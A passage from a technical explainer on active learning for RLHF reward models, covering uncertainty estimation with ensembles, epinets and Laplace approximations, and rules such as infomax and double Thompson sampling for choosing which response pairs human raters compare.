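$$\tilde O\!\left(\left(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\kappa} + B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\right)\sqrt{T \tilde d}\,\right)$$

where $B$ now bounds a measure of how complicated the reward function is. The leading part is $\tilde d \sqrt T / \kappa$. It grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The theorems don't require this. Verma and colleagues add it as a separate assumption, and without it the bound doesn't show that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Since $\tilde d$ includes the pairs from every round, it can keep rising as new prompts arrive. It is also larger than the corresponding quantity for ordinary neural bandits, because there are more pairs than single options.

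The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they differ by at most 2 and the factor $1/\kappa$ is moderate, at about 9.5. If rewards could differ by 10, it would be about 22,000, and comparisons with such lopsided odds provide little information. The theorem also assumes that no two inputs are identical in the network's linear form, which strictly speaking means that the same prompt and response could never appear in two rounds.

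The most demanding condition is on the width $m$ of the network, which has to be large enough for the linear approximation to hold throughout training. For a network with $L$ layers, one of the four requirements is

$$\frac{m}{(\log m)^3} \ge C\, T^{14} L^{18} \lambda^{-8}$$

with a constant $C$ that the theorem leaves unspecified. After only 100 comparisons, $T^{14}$ is $10^{28}$. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raises the required width more than 16,000-fold.

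The networks in the experiments of Verma and colleagues had two hidden layers of width 50. Each round offered five options with five random features each, and a formula supplied the true rewards and the simulated choices. One reward was ten times the square of a weighted sum, and the other was a cosine. The squared reward averages about 5.6 under their sampling scheme, well above the theorem's limit of 1. To make the method more practical, they also computed gradients at the current weights instead of the initial ones, replaced the penalty for leaving $\theta_0$ with a penalty on large weights, fixed $\nu$ at 1, and retrained the network only every 20 rounds.

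Over 20 repetitions, both neural algorithms had lower regret than three baselines, including CoLSTIM, but all three baselines assume a linear reward. The square and cosine rewards take the same value at a point and at its mirror image, so the best linear fit to either is flat, and a linear learner can't discover which options are good. The result shows that the neural network was needed, but measuring how much the choice of pairs contributed would require a comparison with the same network trained on random pairs.

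Verma and colleagues suggest using their method to collect preference data. A language model would generate many responses to a prompt, and the algorithm would pick two for the rater. The width formula is an obstacle because its matrix has a row and a column for every weight. The test networks had about 2,800 weights, which gives nearly eight million entries. For a model with seven billion weights, the matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

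## How can a large neural network represent its uncertainty about human preferences?

Double Thompson sampling needs draws from the reward functions that the data still allow. So does infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across those functions. An ordinary reward model provides only one function. In principle, the learner could use Bayes' rule to get the rest, starting with a probability distribution over the network's weights and shifting it towards weights that predicted the raters' choices well. But as Liu and colleagues point out, computing or sampling from that distribution is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. The gradient-based widths of Verma and colleagues are also impractical, because their matrix would be far too large. Practical systems use substitutes that need less computation, and most of these confine the uncertainty to a small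 part of the network.

### Small heads on a shared backbone

The simplest substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that each represent one plausible reward function. The learner treats its estimate of human preferences as uncertain where the models disagree. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed ensembles used this way in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, for a toy language problem.

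Training ten full copies of a large model would take about ten times as much compute as training one, so the members of an ensemble usually share nearly all their weights. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a single frozen copy of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. This *backbone* turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the *embedding*. Ten small networks, or *heads*, each turn the embedding into a score. The learner draws a plausible reward function by picking a head at random.

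The heads start from different random weights, but they train on the same comparisons and could end up agreeing everywhere. To prevent this, the loss penalises each head for moving away from its own starting weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal{L}_R(\theta_k) + \lambda\,\big\|\theta_k-\theta_k^{0}\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\theta_k$ holds the weights of head $k$, and $\theta_k^0$ holds their starting values. Suppose each head is a weighted sum of the two features from the earlier example, accuracy and warmth, and raters have only compared responses of equal warmth. These comparisons pull the accuracy weight to about the same value in every head. They contain no information about the warmth weight, so the penalty keeps it at its random start. For two equally accurate responses, one of them warmer by one unit, three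 heads might then predict:

| Head | Starting warmth weight | Chance that the warmer response wins | Same chance if the penalty pulled weights to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | −1.1 | 25% | 50% |

With ordinary weight decay (last column), all three heads would predict 50%, just as they would if the data had shown that raters are evenly split on warmth. In a real head, though, each weight affects the scores of many responses, so training on familiar responses also moves the scores of unfamiliar ones. Weight decay limits this movement but doesn't stop it.

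Liu and colleagues print the penalty with a minus sign in their paper on SEA. This must be a misprint, because their text describes regularisation towards the initial weights. The minus sign would make the penalty lower the loss as the heads moved away from those weights. In the example, the warmth weights could grow without limit, and the loss would have no minimum.

It is less clear how much the penalty helps in practice. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, tuned an ensemble of 20 heads on ten backbones, and the best setting for two of them left the penalty out. But the tuning used held-out comparisons from the same dataset as the training data. Such comparisons contain few responses unlike any in the training data, and those are the responses for which the penalty should matter most.

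*RewardUQ* adds a second penalty that keeps scores close to zero. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one head might score two responses 3 and 2 while another scores them −1 and −2. Both heads give the same difference, but each response's own reward looks very uncertain. Methods that put an interval around each reward would therefore make the intervals too wide. Infomax doesn't have this problem because it computes a choice probability within each head before comparing heads.

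### Random priors that stay fixed

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed another way to keep the heads apart in 2018. Each head becomes the sum of two networks that read the same embedding $e$:

$$r_k(x,y) = d_k(e) + p_k(e)$$

Training leaves the random starting weights of the *prior network* $p_k$ unchanged and adjusts only $d_k$, so that the sum $p_k + d_k$ fits the comparisons. If $p_k$ scores one response 2 higher than another and the comparisons support a difference of 0.5, $d_k$ learns to contribute −1.5 to the difference. For responses unlike any in the data, $d_k$ has learned no such correction, and the heads' predictions differ because their prior networks differ. How far a correction carries over to new responses depends on how $d_k$ generalises, which the developer doesn't control directly.

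Some evidence supports using the priors. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles on synthetic classification problems and found that the ensembles needed the priors to perform well with little data. They also proved that in a linear problem with normally distributed noise, a network with random priors can approach the exact Bayesian answer if training adds random noise to the targets.

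The added noise matters because without it every head fits the same chance results. If a response won its only comparison by luck, all the heads rate it higher, and their disagreement understates the learner's uncertainty. Osband and colleagues suggest leaving out a random part of the data for each head when labels are noisy. Labels in image classification usually have little noise, since the same picture almost always gets the same label, but preferences are much noisier. When Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater judged the same pair twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average.

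### Epistemic neural networks

Osband and colleagues grouped these designs under one definition, the *epistemic neural network*. Such a network takes an extra random input $z$, the *epistemic index*, and the way its output varies with $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble, $z$ is the number that identifies the head.

The definition makes it possible to test whether a network distinguishes missing data from genuine disagreement between raters. A single prediction can't reveal this, but a joint prediction about two choices can. Given $z$, the network treats the choices $c_1$ and $c_2$ as independent, and then it averages over $z$:

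$$P(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(c_1 \mid z)\,P(c_2 \mid z)\big]$$

Suppose two raters compare responses P and Q. If both heads of a two-head ensemble give P a 50% chance, the chance that both raters pick P is 25%. If one head gives P a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the chance that both raters pick P is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41$. Once the first rater has picked P, the predicted chance that the second will do so stays at 50% in the first ensemble but rises to 82% in the second, so the first rater's answer is informative only for the second ensemble.

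Osband and colleagues proved that a network can predict individual outcomes well and still, in some decision problems, lead to choices no better than random guessing. Accurate joint predictions, by contrast, lead to nearly optimal choices in any decision problem of the kind they consider.

They also designed the *epinet*, a small network that takes the backbone's embedding and a random vector $z$ as input and adds its output to the backbone's prediction. The backbone needs to run only once for any number of draws of $z$. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of them. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that epinets also beat ensembles at joint prediction when the test data differ from the training data. Reward models face such a shift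 whenever the policy changes, but these results come from image classifiers, whose labels are far less noisy than human preferences.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 reward model

The largest of these designs comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their reward model combines an ensemble with random priors on a Gemma backbone of about nine billion parameters:

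| Part | Number | Hidden layers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 1 | Gemma transformer | Learns through the point estimate |
| Point-estimate head | 1 | Two, width 1,024 | Learns |
| Prior networks | 100 | Two, width 256 | None |
| Differential networks | 100 | Two, width 1,024 | Learn, with the backbone held fixed |

The epistemic index runs from 0 to 100. At 0, the model returns the point estimate, its single best guess at the reward. At any other value, it returns the sum of the outputs of the prior and differential networks with that number. An epinet would also add the base prediction, but Asghari and colleagues don't make clear whether their model does. They put the increase in parameters at well under 5%.

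Each batch of 64 comparisons leads to two updates. The first trains the point estimate, and its gradients change both the point estimate's head and the backbone. The second trains each differential network separately on the same 64 choices. Its gradients stop at the embedding, so training these 100 networks, which represent uncertainty, does not change the backbone. Osband and colleagues had stopped gradients the same way in the epinet because doing so more reliably produced models that did well on new data.

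Unlike Dwaracherla and colleagues' backbone, which stayed fixed, this one changes during training. As it does, the embedding of a given response shifts, so the prior networks' scores for that response shift too, even though their weights don't change. The differential networks have to keep correcting for this.

The hundred-head ensemble may also be larger than necessary. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that gains levelled off at around ten heads, but they used double Thompson sampling, which needs only two draws per pair. Asghari and colleagues use infomax, which needs an estimate of the variance. If the heads' predictions are roughly normally distributed, the typical error in estimating their standard deviation is about 24% with ten heads and about 7% with a hundred.

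### Dropout, Laplace approximations and adapters

*Monte Carlo dropout* produces many predictions from one network by switching off a random subset of its units on each run. Mehta and colleagues used it to estimate uncertainty from a policy trained with DPO, since the policy's probabilities imply a reward. Dropout takes little compute, but the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the developer sets, and Osband and colleagues cite work showing that it can approximate the Bayesian answer very poorly.

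A *Laplace approximation* fits one linear head, $r = \theta^\top e$, and treats the weights around the best fit as normally distributed. The uncertainty about a response's reward is then $\sqrt{e^\top H^{-1} e}$, where

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,\big(e_s^w - e_s^l\big)\big(e_s^w - e_s^l\big)^\top$$

The sum runs over past comparisons. For each comparison $s$, $e_s^w$ and $e_s^l$ are the embeddings of the winner and the loser, and $p_s$ is the predicted chance of the outcome. This is the ellipsoid from the linear dueling bandit, with the embedding as the feature vector. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, $H$ has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends this kind of method alongside ensembles because it needs only one pass through the network.

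*RewardUQ* omits the factor $p_s(1-p_s)$, as some earlier work did, to avoid recomputing the whole sum after every update. Because this factor is at most 1/4, omitting it reduces the uncertainty to about half its proper size or less wherever the data outweigh $\lambda$. The result is therefore more reliable for ranking responses by uncertainty than for measuring how uncertain each one is.

*Low-rank adapters* are small trainable matrices added to a model's layers. If each ensemble member has its own adapters, the members can differ in how they represent a response as well as in how they score it. This takes much more compute than adding heads. *RewardUQ* trained eight members at a time and used backbones of at most four billion parameters.

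### How good are the estimates?

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a reward model's joint predictions directly. They drew two comparisons at random, repeated them in random order and scored the model on its prediction of all the outcomes together. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble predicted them jointly much better. A single reward model is a weak baseline for this test because it can't express epistemic uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the result a sanity check, and it doesn't show how close the ensemble came to the exact Bayesian answer. Asghari and colleagues report neither a joint-prediction test nor a calibration test for their larger ensemble, so readers have to judge its quality indirectly, from the performance of the policies it helped to train.

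A model is well *calibrated* if responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* compared heads, adapters, dropout and a Laplace approximation after training on about 62,000 comparisons, with a final test on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. On Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method's predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. Outcomes fell outside the predicted bounds by less than one point on average.

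These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the tuning had already screened out badly calibrated settings and the measure for the bounds counts only violations. A method that always predicted "between 0% and 100%" would get a perfect score. To correct for this, *RewardUQ* ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, but the heads beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

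For choosing comparisons, the order of the uncertainty estimates may matter more than their size. Doubling every variance, for example, would not change which pairs infomax picks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) comes closer to testing this order. It ranks examples by estimated uncertainty and measures the prediction error on the least uncertain half.

The training labels may also harm calibration. A rater who slightly prefers a response and one who strongly prefers it record the same choice, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* argues that training on these hard labels makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. It suggests recording the rater's confidence, which a language model judge can supply. Over many similar comparisons, the frequency of each choice would reveal the preference probability anyway, so the lost information should matter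 most where data are scarce, which is also where an active learner relies most on its uncertainty estimates.

### What the heads cannot be uncertain about

Heads can disagree only about differences that appear in the embedding. Suppose two solutions to a maths problem are identical except for a wrong sign, and the backbone gives them the same embedding. Each head then gives both solutions the same score and predicts an even split. The variance is zero however many heads there are, so infomax would pass over the pair even though a rater could immediately pick the better solution.

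If the backbone is also trained, it may come to encode the sign, but only if other comparisons train the point estimate to use it. The backbone may also stop encoding a feature that the point estimate doesn't use, and then none of the heads can use it. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper inside the network as future work.

All the heads also share the Bradley-Terry assumption. In the pizza example, they would all make the same wrong prediction, so their agreement would look like certainty.

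No study listed here isolates the effect of sharing a backbone, but *RewardUQ* offers indirect evidence. On general-purpose Qwen3 backbones, the two methods with a fixed backbone did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the rest of the model. The fixed-backbone methods improved greatly on Skywork backbones, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Developers can download such a backbone for everyday chat, but there may be none for a new specialist field, where comparisons are expensive and good uncertainty estimates would save the most money.

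## Which two responses should be shown to the rater?

An ensemble of heads gives the learner a set of plausible reward functions, but the learner also needs responses to choose from. Bandit rules assume that it can search every option for the one with the highest reward, or every pair for the most uncertain one. Such a search is impossible for text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different responses of only 20 tokens.

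The learner usually chooses the two responses from a shortlist. For each prompt, the language model writes $N$ candidate responses, and the learner applies the bandit rule only to those. Dwaracherla and colleagues set $N$ to 100, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. Comparing all the pairs takes little compute because each head scores each candidate only once. Most of the extra compute goes into writing the 100 responses, fifty times as many as passive exploration needs. That may be worthwhile with human raters, but it is less clearly so with cheap simulated ones.

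The shortlist also limits what the learner can discover. If the model writes a certain kind of answer once in 100 attempts, a shortlist of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the rate is once in 10,000, the chance falls to 1%. This is the coverage problem again, and a better selection rule can't solve it.

### Four rules for picking a pair

In passive exploration, the learner samples two responses from the language model and redraws the second if it is the same as the first.

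Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model, the learner's best guess. The learner gives each candidate $y_i$ the probability

$$q_i = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp\big(r(x,y_n)/\tau\big)}$$

and draws two different candidates from this distribution. At a very high temperature $\tau$, all candidates are about equally likely, as in passive exploration. Near zero, the learner nearly always shows the two with the highest scores. Since it has no measure of uncertainty, it may keep passing over a good response that the reward model has scored too low by mistake.

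Infomax uses $M$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_M$ drawn from an epistemic neural network. For every pair of candidates, the learner computes the choice probability under each function:

$$p_m(i,j) = \sigma\big(r_m(x,y_i) - r_m(x,y_j)\big)$$

It then shows the pair for which these $M$ probabilities have the largest variance. Dwaracherla and colleagues' pseudocode uses $R_i/(R_i+R_j)$ instead of the sigmoid, where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two rewards. This must be a slip, because rewards of 1.2 and −3 would give a probability of −0.67, and their training loss implies the sigmoid.

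In double Thompson sampling, the learner draws two reward functions and pairs the best response under the first with the best under the second. If both are the same response, the learner redraws the second function, up to 30 times in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, and picks the second response at random if they still match. This prevents the learner from comparing a response with itself, which the original algorithm allowed, so the objection that double Thompson sampling is meant for a different goal is weaker for this version.

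### Where infomax and double Thompson sampling differ

Suppose that a shortlist has three responses and the learner considers four reward functions equally likely:

| Reward function | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | B |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −3.0 | A |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | B |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −3.0 | A |

The choice probabilities and their variances are then:

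| Pair | Chance that the first wins, functions 1 and 3 | Same chance, functions 2 and 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 52% | 99% | 0.053 |
| B against C | 57% | 98% | 0.042 |
| A against B | 45% | 55% | 0.002 |

With infomax, the learner shows A and C, although C is not the best response under any of the four functions. With double Thompson sampling, it shows A and B. Each draw is equally likely to make A or B the favourite, and the learner redraws until it has both. C could appear only if 30 draws in a row repeated the first choice, a chance of about one in a billion.

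Comparing A with C is useful in this example, although Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax can waste comparisons on responses already known to be poor. C scores well only under the functions that rank B above A, so the rater's choice between A and C is also evidence about whether A is better than B. If the rater picks C, the chance that A is the best response drops from 50% to 3%, and if the rater picks A, it rises to 65%. Comparing A with B would move it only to 45% or 55%.

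The objection applies when the uncertainty about C is unrelated to the order of A and B. Suppose the four functions instead combined each of the two orders with each of C's two scores. Infomax would still select a pair that includes C, with a variance of 0.047. But if that pair were A and C, the rater's answer would move the chance that A is best only to 47% or 51%, a smaller change than comparing A and B directly would produce.

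Double Thompson sampling also has a weakness, because it ignores how much reward would be lost by picking the worse response. A and B differ by only 0.2 in reward, so picking the worse one would lose little. With such a small difference, raters would split about 55 to 45. If the learner had to rely on votes about this pair alone, it would need about 270 of them for a 95% chance that the majority favoured the better response.

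The variance in infomax is also only a stand-in for information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe variance across an ensemble as the most common rule of its kind, but they use the expected information gain instead:

$$I = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probability $p$, which is one bit for an even split and zero when the outcome is certain. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is overall, and the second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the learner knew the right reward function. In the example, the two rules rank the pairs in the same order, with gains of 0.25, 0.21 and 0.007 bits. They can also disagree. If two equally likely reward functions predict 45% and 55% for one pair, and 89% and 99% for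 another, the predictions have a variance of 0.0025 for both pairs, but the second pair yields about five times as much information. Zhou and Biyik tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

### The 2024 Gemini Nano experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared all four rules on the same task. In each round, the learner received 32 prompts from a helpfulness dataset published by Anthropic. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidates for each prompt, the rule picked a pair, and a simulated rater chose one response from each pair. The learner then updated its reward model with samples from the latest 3,200 comparisons. Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model, while infomax and double Thompson sampling used the ten-head ensemble.

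The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It correctly predicted about 75% of the held-out human choices. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the larger model because people may judge in more complex ways than the learner's reward model can capture. But the rater drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes and which may not describe people's choices exactly.

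The test of a reward model used 2,048 new prompts and a procedure called *best-of-N*. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The simulated rater then gave the probability that it would prefer this response to a single ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The number of responses plays much the same role as the KL penalty, since selecting from a larger set moves the output further from what Gemini Nano would normally generate.

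Double Thompson sampling did best over five repetitions. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it kept collecting information that didn't help find good responses.

Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures, where the learner shows roughly the two highest-scoring candidates. No other rule tested with a single reward model did better, including one that always showed the top candidate and drew only its opponent at random. Double Thompson sampling outperformed Boltzmann exploration by a wide margin, which suggests that much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimates. Better predictions are a less likely explanation, because its ensemble predicted individual choices about as well as the single reward model did.

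One of the test prompts illustrates how uncertainty can help. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. At some points during training, the ensemble's estimate of this probability was below one half, but the upper end of its uncertainty range stayed above one half. By 40,000 comparisons the estimate was also above one half, while the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still scored the wrong response higher. However, this is only one prompt, and the rater's preference was close to even.

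The tenfold figure measures comparisons saved, not how much better the responses became. Dwaracherla and colleagues plot the win rates without stating their values, and all the curves flatten out, so a small difference in win rate there corresponds to a large difference in the number of comparisons. They also suggest that the saving grows with the amount of feedback and could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but they call their plots inconclusive on this point and tested far fewer interactions.

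The main limitation is that Gemini Nano, which wrote the candidate responses, was never updated, so the learner's progress never improved the candidates. The reward model's task was also easier than in ordinary RLHF, because it only had to rank the kind of responses it had trained on. A product built this way would have to generate 100 responses for every answer it gave. Systems that update the language model avoid this and can improve their candidates, but their reward models have to stay accurate as the language model's responses change.

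### Pairs for training a policy directly

Which pair is best also depends on what the developer does with the answer. Dwaracherla and colleagues used comparisons to train a reward model that then picked from a shortlist. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also used them as training data for DPO. Its shortlist was more varied, with one response from each of 30 open models. After a language model had judged the chosen pairs, the same eight-billion-parameter model was the starting point for every training run:

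| Selection rule | Gain after DPO, average of four benchmarks | Gain as a reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |

For DPO, infomax and double Thompson sampling both did worse than random pairs. Double Thompson sampling found strong responses but paired them with each other. The rater's choice between two similarly good responses is noisy, and the policy has little difference to learn from. Random pairs from 30 models of very different quality would often have a clear winner. For reward models, double Thompson sampling was again worse than random pairs, while infomax and random pairs performed too similarly to tell which was better.

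*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a different version of infomax, which picks the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the choice probability. It computes these bounds from a separate interval for each response's reward. If two responses have uncertain rewards that rise and fall together, the pair can therefore look uncertain even when every head ranks them in the same order. For this reason, the poor DPO result may not carry over exactly to the variance rule.

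The last rule in the table, double reversed Thompson sampling, was designed to produce clear contrasts by pairing the best candidate under one draw with the worst under another. In the example with A, B and C, all four reward functions rank C last, so this rule would always show C with A or B, whereas double Thompson sampling would almost never show C.

### Learning one user's taste with a frozen model

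Leaving the language model unchanged has advantages when the goal is to suit one person, because training a separate model for every user would be expensive. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, use a dueling-bandit rule to steer a frozen model while it writes. Their method doesn't sample complete candidates. It builds two responses side by side, and at each step it considers the 40 most likely next tokens for each response. For the first response, it picks the token that maximises

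$$\pi(v \mid y_1) + \omega\, r([y_1, v])$$

where $y_1$ is the prompt and text so far, $v$ is a possible next token and $r$ is a small reward network trained on the user's earlier choices. The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the user's taste counts against the model's own habits. For the second response, the rule adds an uncertainty bonus:

$$\pi(v \mid y_2) + \omega\, r([y_2, v]) + \omega\nu\,\big\|\nabla r([y_2,v]) - \nabla r([y_1,v_1])\big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

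Here $v_1$ is the token just chosen for the first response. The last term is the gradient-based width from neural dueling bandits. In it, $V$ records the differences between earlier pairs, and $\nu$ sets the weight on exploration. The first response is the learner's best attempt to please the user. With the second, the learner also explores something the user's choices haven't yet tested. After the user picks one, the reward network is trained on that choice.

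This method can produce responses that the model would rarely write by itself, so the shortlist limits it less. But the reward network trains only on finished responses and has to score unfinished ones at every step. Choosing the best token at each step may also not lead to the best full response.

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Reward scores rose sharply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60. T-POP's responses beat those of the unsteered model 94.2% of the time on average, but GPT-4o also judged this test. Prompting the model for the preferred style, without any learning, won about 89% of the time.

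On Llama-3.1-8B, T-POP had almost the same average reward score as AMULET, an earlier steering method (0.535 against 0.5325), and a slightly lower average win rate. None of these tests compares the bandit rule with ordinary pairs from the same system, so they don't show how much the exploration bonus contributed.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base reward functions, learned in advance from other users' choices. Only the weights are unknown for a new user. Their method finds the most uncertain combination of weights and generates two responses that differ along it for the user to compare. In tests on data labelled largely by language models, 15 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

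This rule is close to infomax because it favours uncertainty of any kind. It may work better here than it did in the later rounds with Gemini Nano because each user is described by only a handful of weights, so there is little irrelevant information to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 questions and then judged 15 pairs, each containing a personalised response and GPT-4o's default one. The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The volunteer study did not include a comparison with random questions, so the evidence that choosing the questions saves effort still comes from the simulated labels.

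A simpler option is to choose between instructions instead of texts. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) does this with a frozen model and six teaching styles, such as a rigorous prover or a patient coach. For each question from a simulated student, the learner picks two styles before the model writes anything, so the model writes only two answers. Each student asks 24 questions, and both answers to each one count towards regret.

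In this setting, with six options and short sessions, the rule for choosing pairs made little difference, and a good starting guess about the student mattered far more. For learners based on Thompson sampling, Puech and colleagues compared showing the two best styles under one draw with showing the best style under each of two draws. The choice changed regret above the unavoidable minimum by at most 2.1%. Their own system can accept a worse pair now if the answer should help later in the session, but this improved on showing the two styles with the highest expected reward by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing what the system had learned from earlier students raised the same regret by 29% to 31%.

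## What changes when the language model is updated as comparisons arrive?

In the 2024 Gemini Nano experiment, the reward model kept learning, but the language model that generated the candidates stayed the same. Updating the language model too improves the shortlist, because after each round of feedback it generates more of what raters prefer. Later shortlists can then contain responses that the starting model would almost never have produced.

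Suppose raters like answers that state their assumptions, check the result and stay short, and the starting model does each of these independently in 5% of its answers. It does all three in one of every 8,000 answers, so a shortlist of 16 candidates has a 0.2% chance of including such an answer. But the shortlist has a 56% chance of including at least one answer with any given one of these habits, so raters can reward each habit separately. Once updates have raised each habit to half of the model's answers, a shortlist of 16 has an 88% chance of including an answer with all three. If the language model were frozen, that chance would stay at 0.2%, however accurate the reward model became.

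This only works if raters already prefer the intermediate steps. If an answer were better only when all three habits came together, comparisons between ordinary answers would not move the policy towards it. Updating also adds two risks: the reward model has to score responses unlike the ones it was trained on, and a bad update damages the policy that generates all later candidates. SEA, which Liu and colleagues built in 2024, and the system that Asghari and colleagues described in 2026 address these problems differently.

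### The algorithm behind SEA

Liu and colleagues start from an ideal algorithm that no computer could run. When a prompt $x_t$ arrives, the learner draws a reward function $r$ from its beliefs given all past comparisons and takes the best possible response under it:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\, r(x_t, y)$$

The rule for the second response depends on who the rater is. In a live product, the learner keeps drawing reward functions until one of them has a different best response, and shows that one. This is double Thompson sampling, and it protects the user because both responses are the best under some plausible reward function. With a paid annotator, the learner picks the opponent whose result against $y_t$ is hardest to predict:

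$$y_t' = \arg\max_{y}\, \mathrm{Var}_r\Big[\sigma\big(r(x_t,y_t) - r(x_t,y)\big)\Big]$$

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the live-product rule would show A and B. The annotation rule would start with A or B and pair it with C, whose score is the most uncertain.

The annotation rule is a mixture of Thompson sampling and infomax. It often agrees with infomax, but it never compares two responses that are both known to be bad. Suppose the shortlist also contained D and E. Under two of the four reward functions D scores −3 and E scores −6, and under the other two the scores are reversed. Both are certain to be worse than A, but it is unknown which of the two is better. The choice probability for D against E has a variance of 0.205, about four times that of A against C, so infomax would show D and E. The annotation rule would still show C with A or B, because neither D nor E is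 ever the best response, and both would almost certainly lose to A or B.

Three things make the ideal algorithm impossible to run, and SEA has an approximation for each. The learner can't compute its exact beliefs about the reward, so SEA uses an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model of 0.4 billion parameters. It also can't search all possible texts for the best one. Liu and colleagues replace the search with sampling from

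$$q(y) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(U(y)/\eta\big)$$

where $U$ is the quantity to maximise and a small $\eta$ favours high values of it. In practice, SEA takes $\eta$ to zero, so the policy writes 20 candidates and the learner keeps the one with the highest $U$. This is the familiar shortlist, except that the latest policy writes it.

The ideal algorithm contains only beliefs about rewards, but a developer also needs a language model that can write. SEA trains one on the comparisons as they arrive, using DPO or a similar loss. But a policy trained only on the rater's choices can lose the variety needed for exploration. If one head rates very short summaries highest and the policy has stopped writing them, the learner can't show one even when it draws that head. SEA therefore also trains the policy on *pseudo-labels*, for which a randomly chosen head picks the winner instead of the rater.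 This encourages the policy to write responses that individual heads rate highly, so that the learner has suitable candidates whichever head it draws.

### One round of SEA

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarising Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 comparisons. The policies were Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already trained on example summaries. The simulated rater was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always chose the response it scored higher, so its choices had none of the random variation that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

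A round uses a batch of 128 posts:

1. The current policy writes 20 summaries of each post.
2. For each post, the learner draws a head at random and takes that head's favourite summary. It picks the opponent by one of the two rules above.
3. The rater chooses a winner. After the first 1,000 comparisons, a randomly drawn head does this for about 30% of the training pairs instead.
4. The heads train on five batches drawn at random from all the rater's comparisons so far.
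5. The policy takes a DPO step on the new pairs, including the pseudo-labelled ones.

The heads never train on pseudo-labels, because those labels are the heads' own guesses. The pseudo-labels contain no new information about the rater's preferences, but they let the policy learn more from each comparison. Liu and colleagues liken this to Dyna, a 1990 design in which a program learns a model of its environment and then trains partly on simulated experience from that model.

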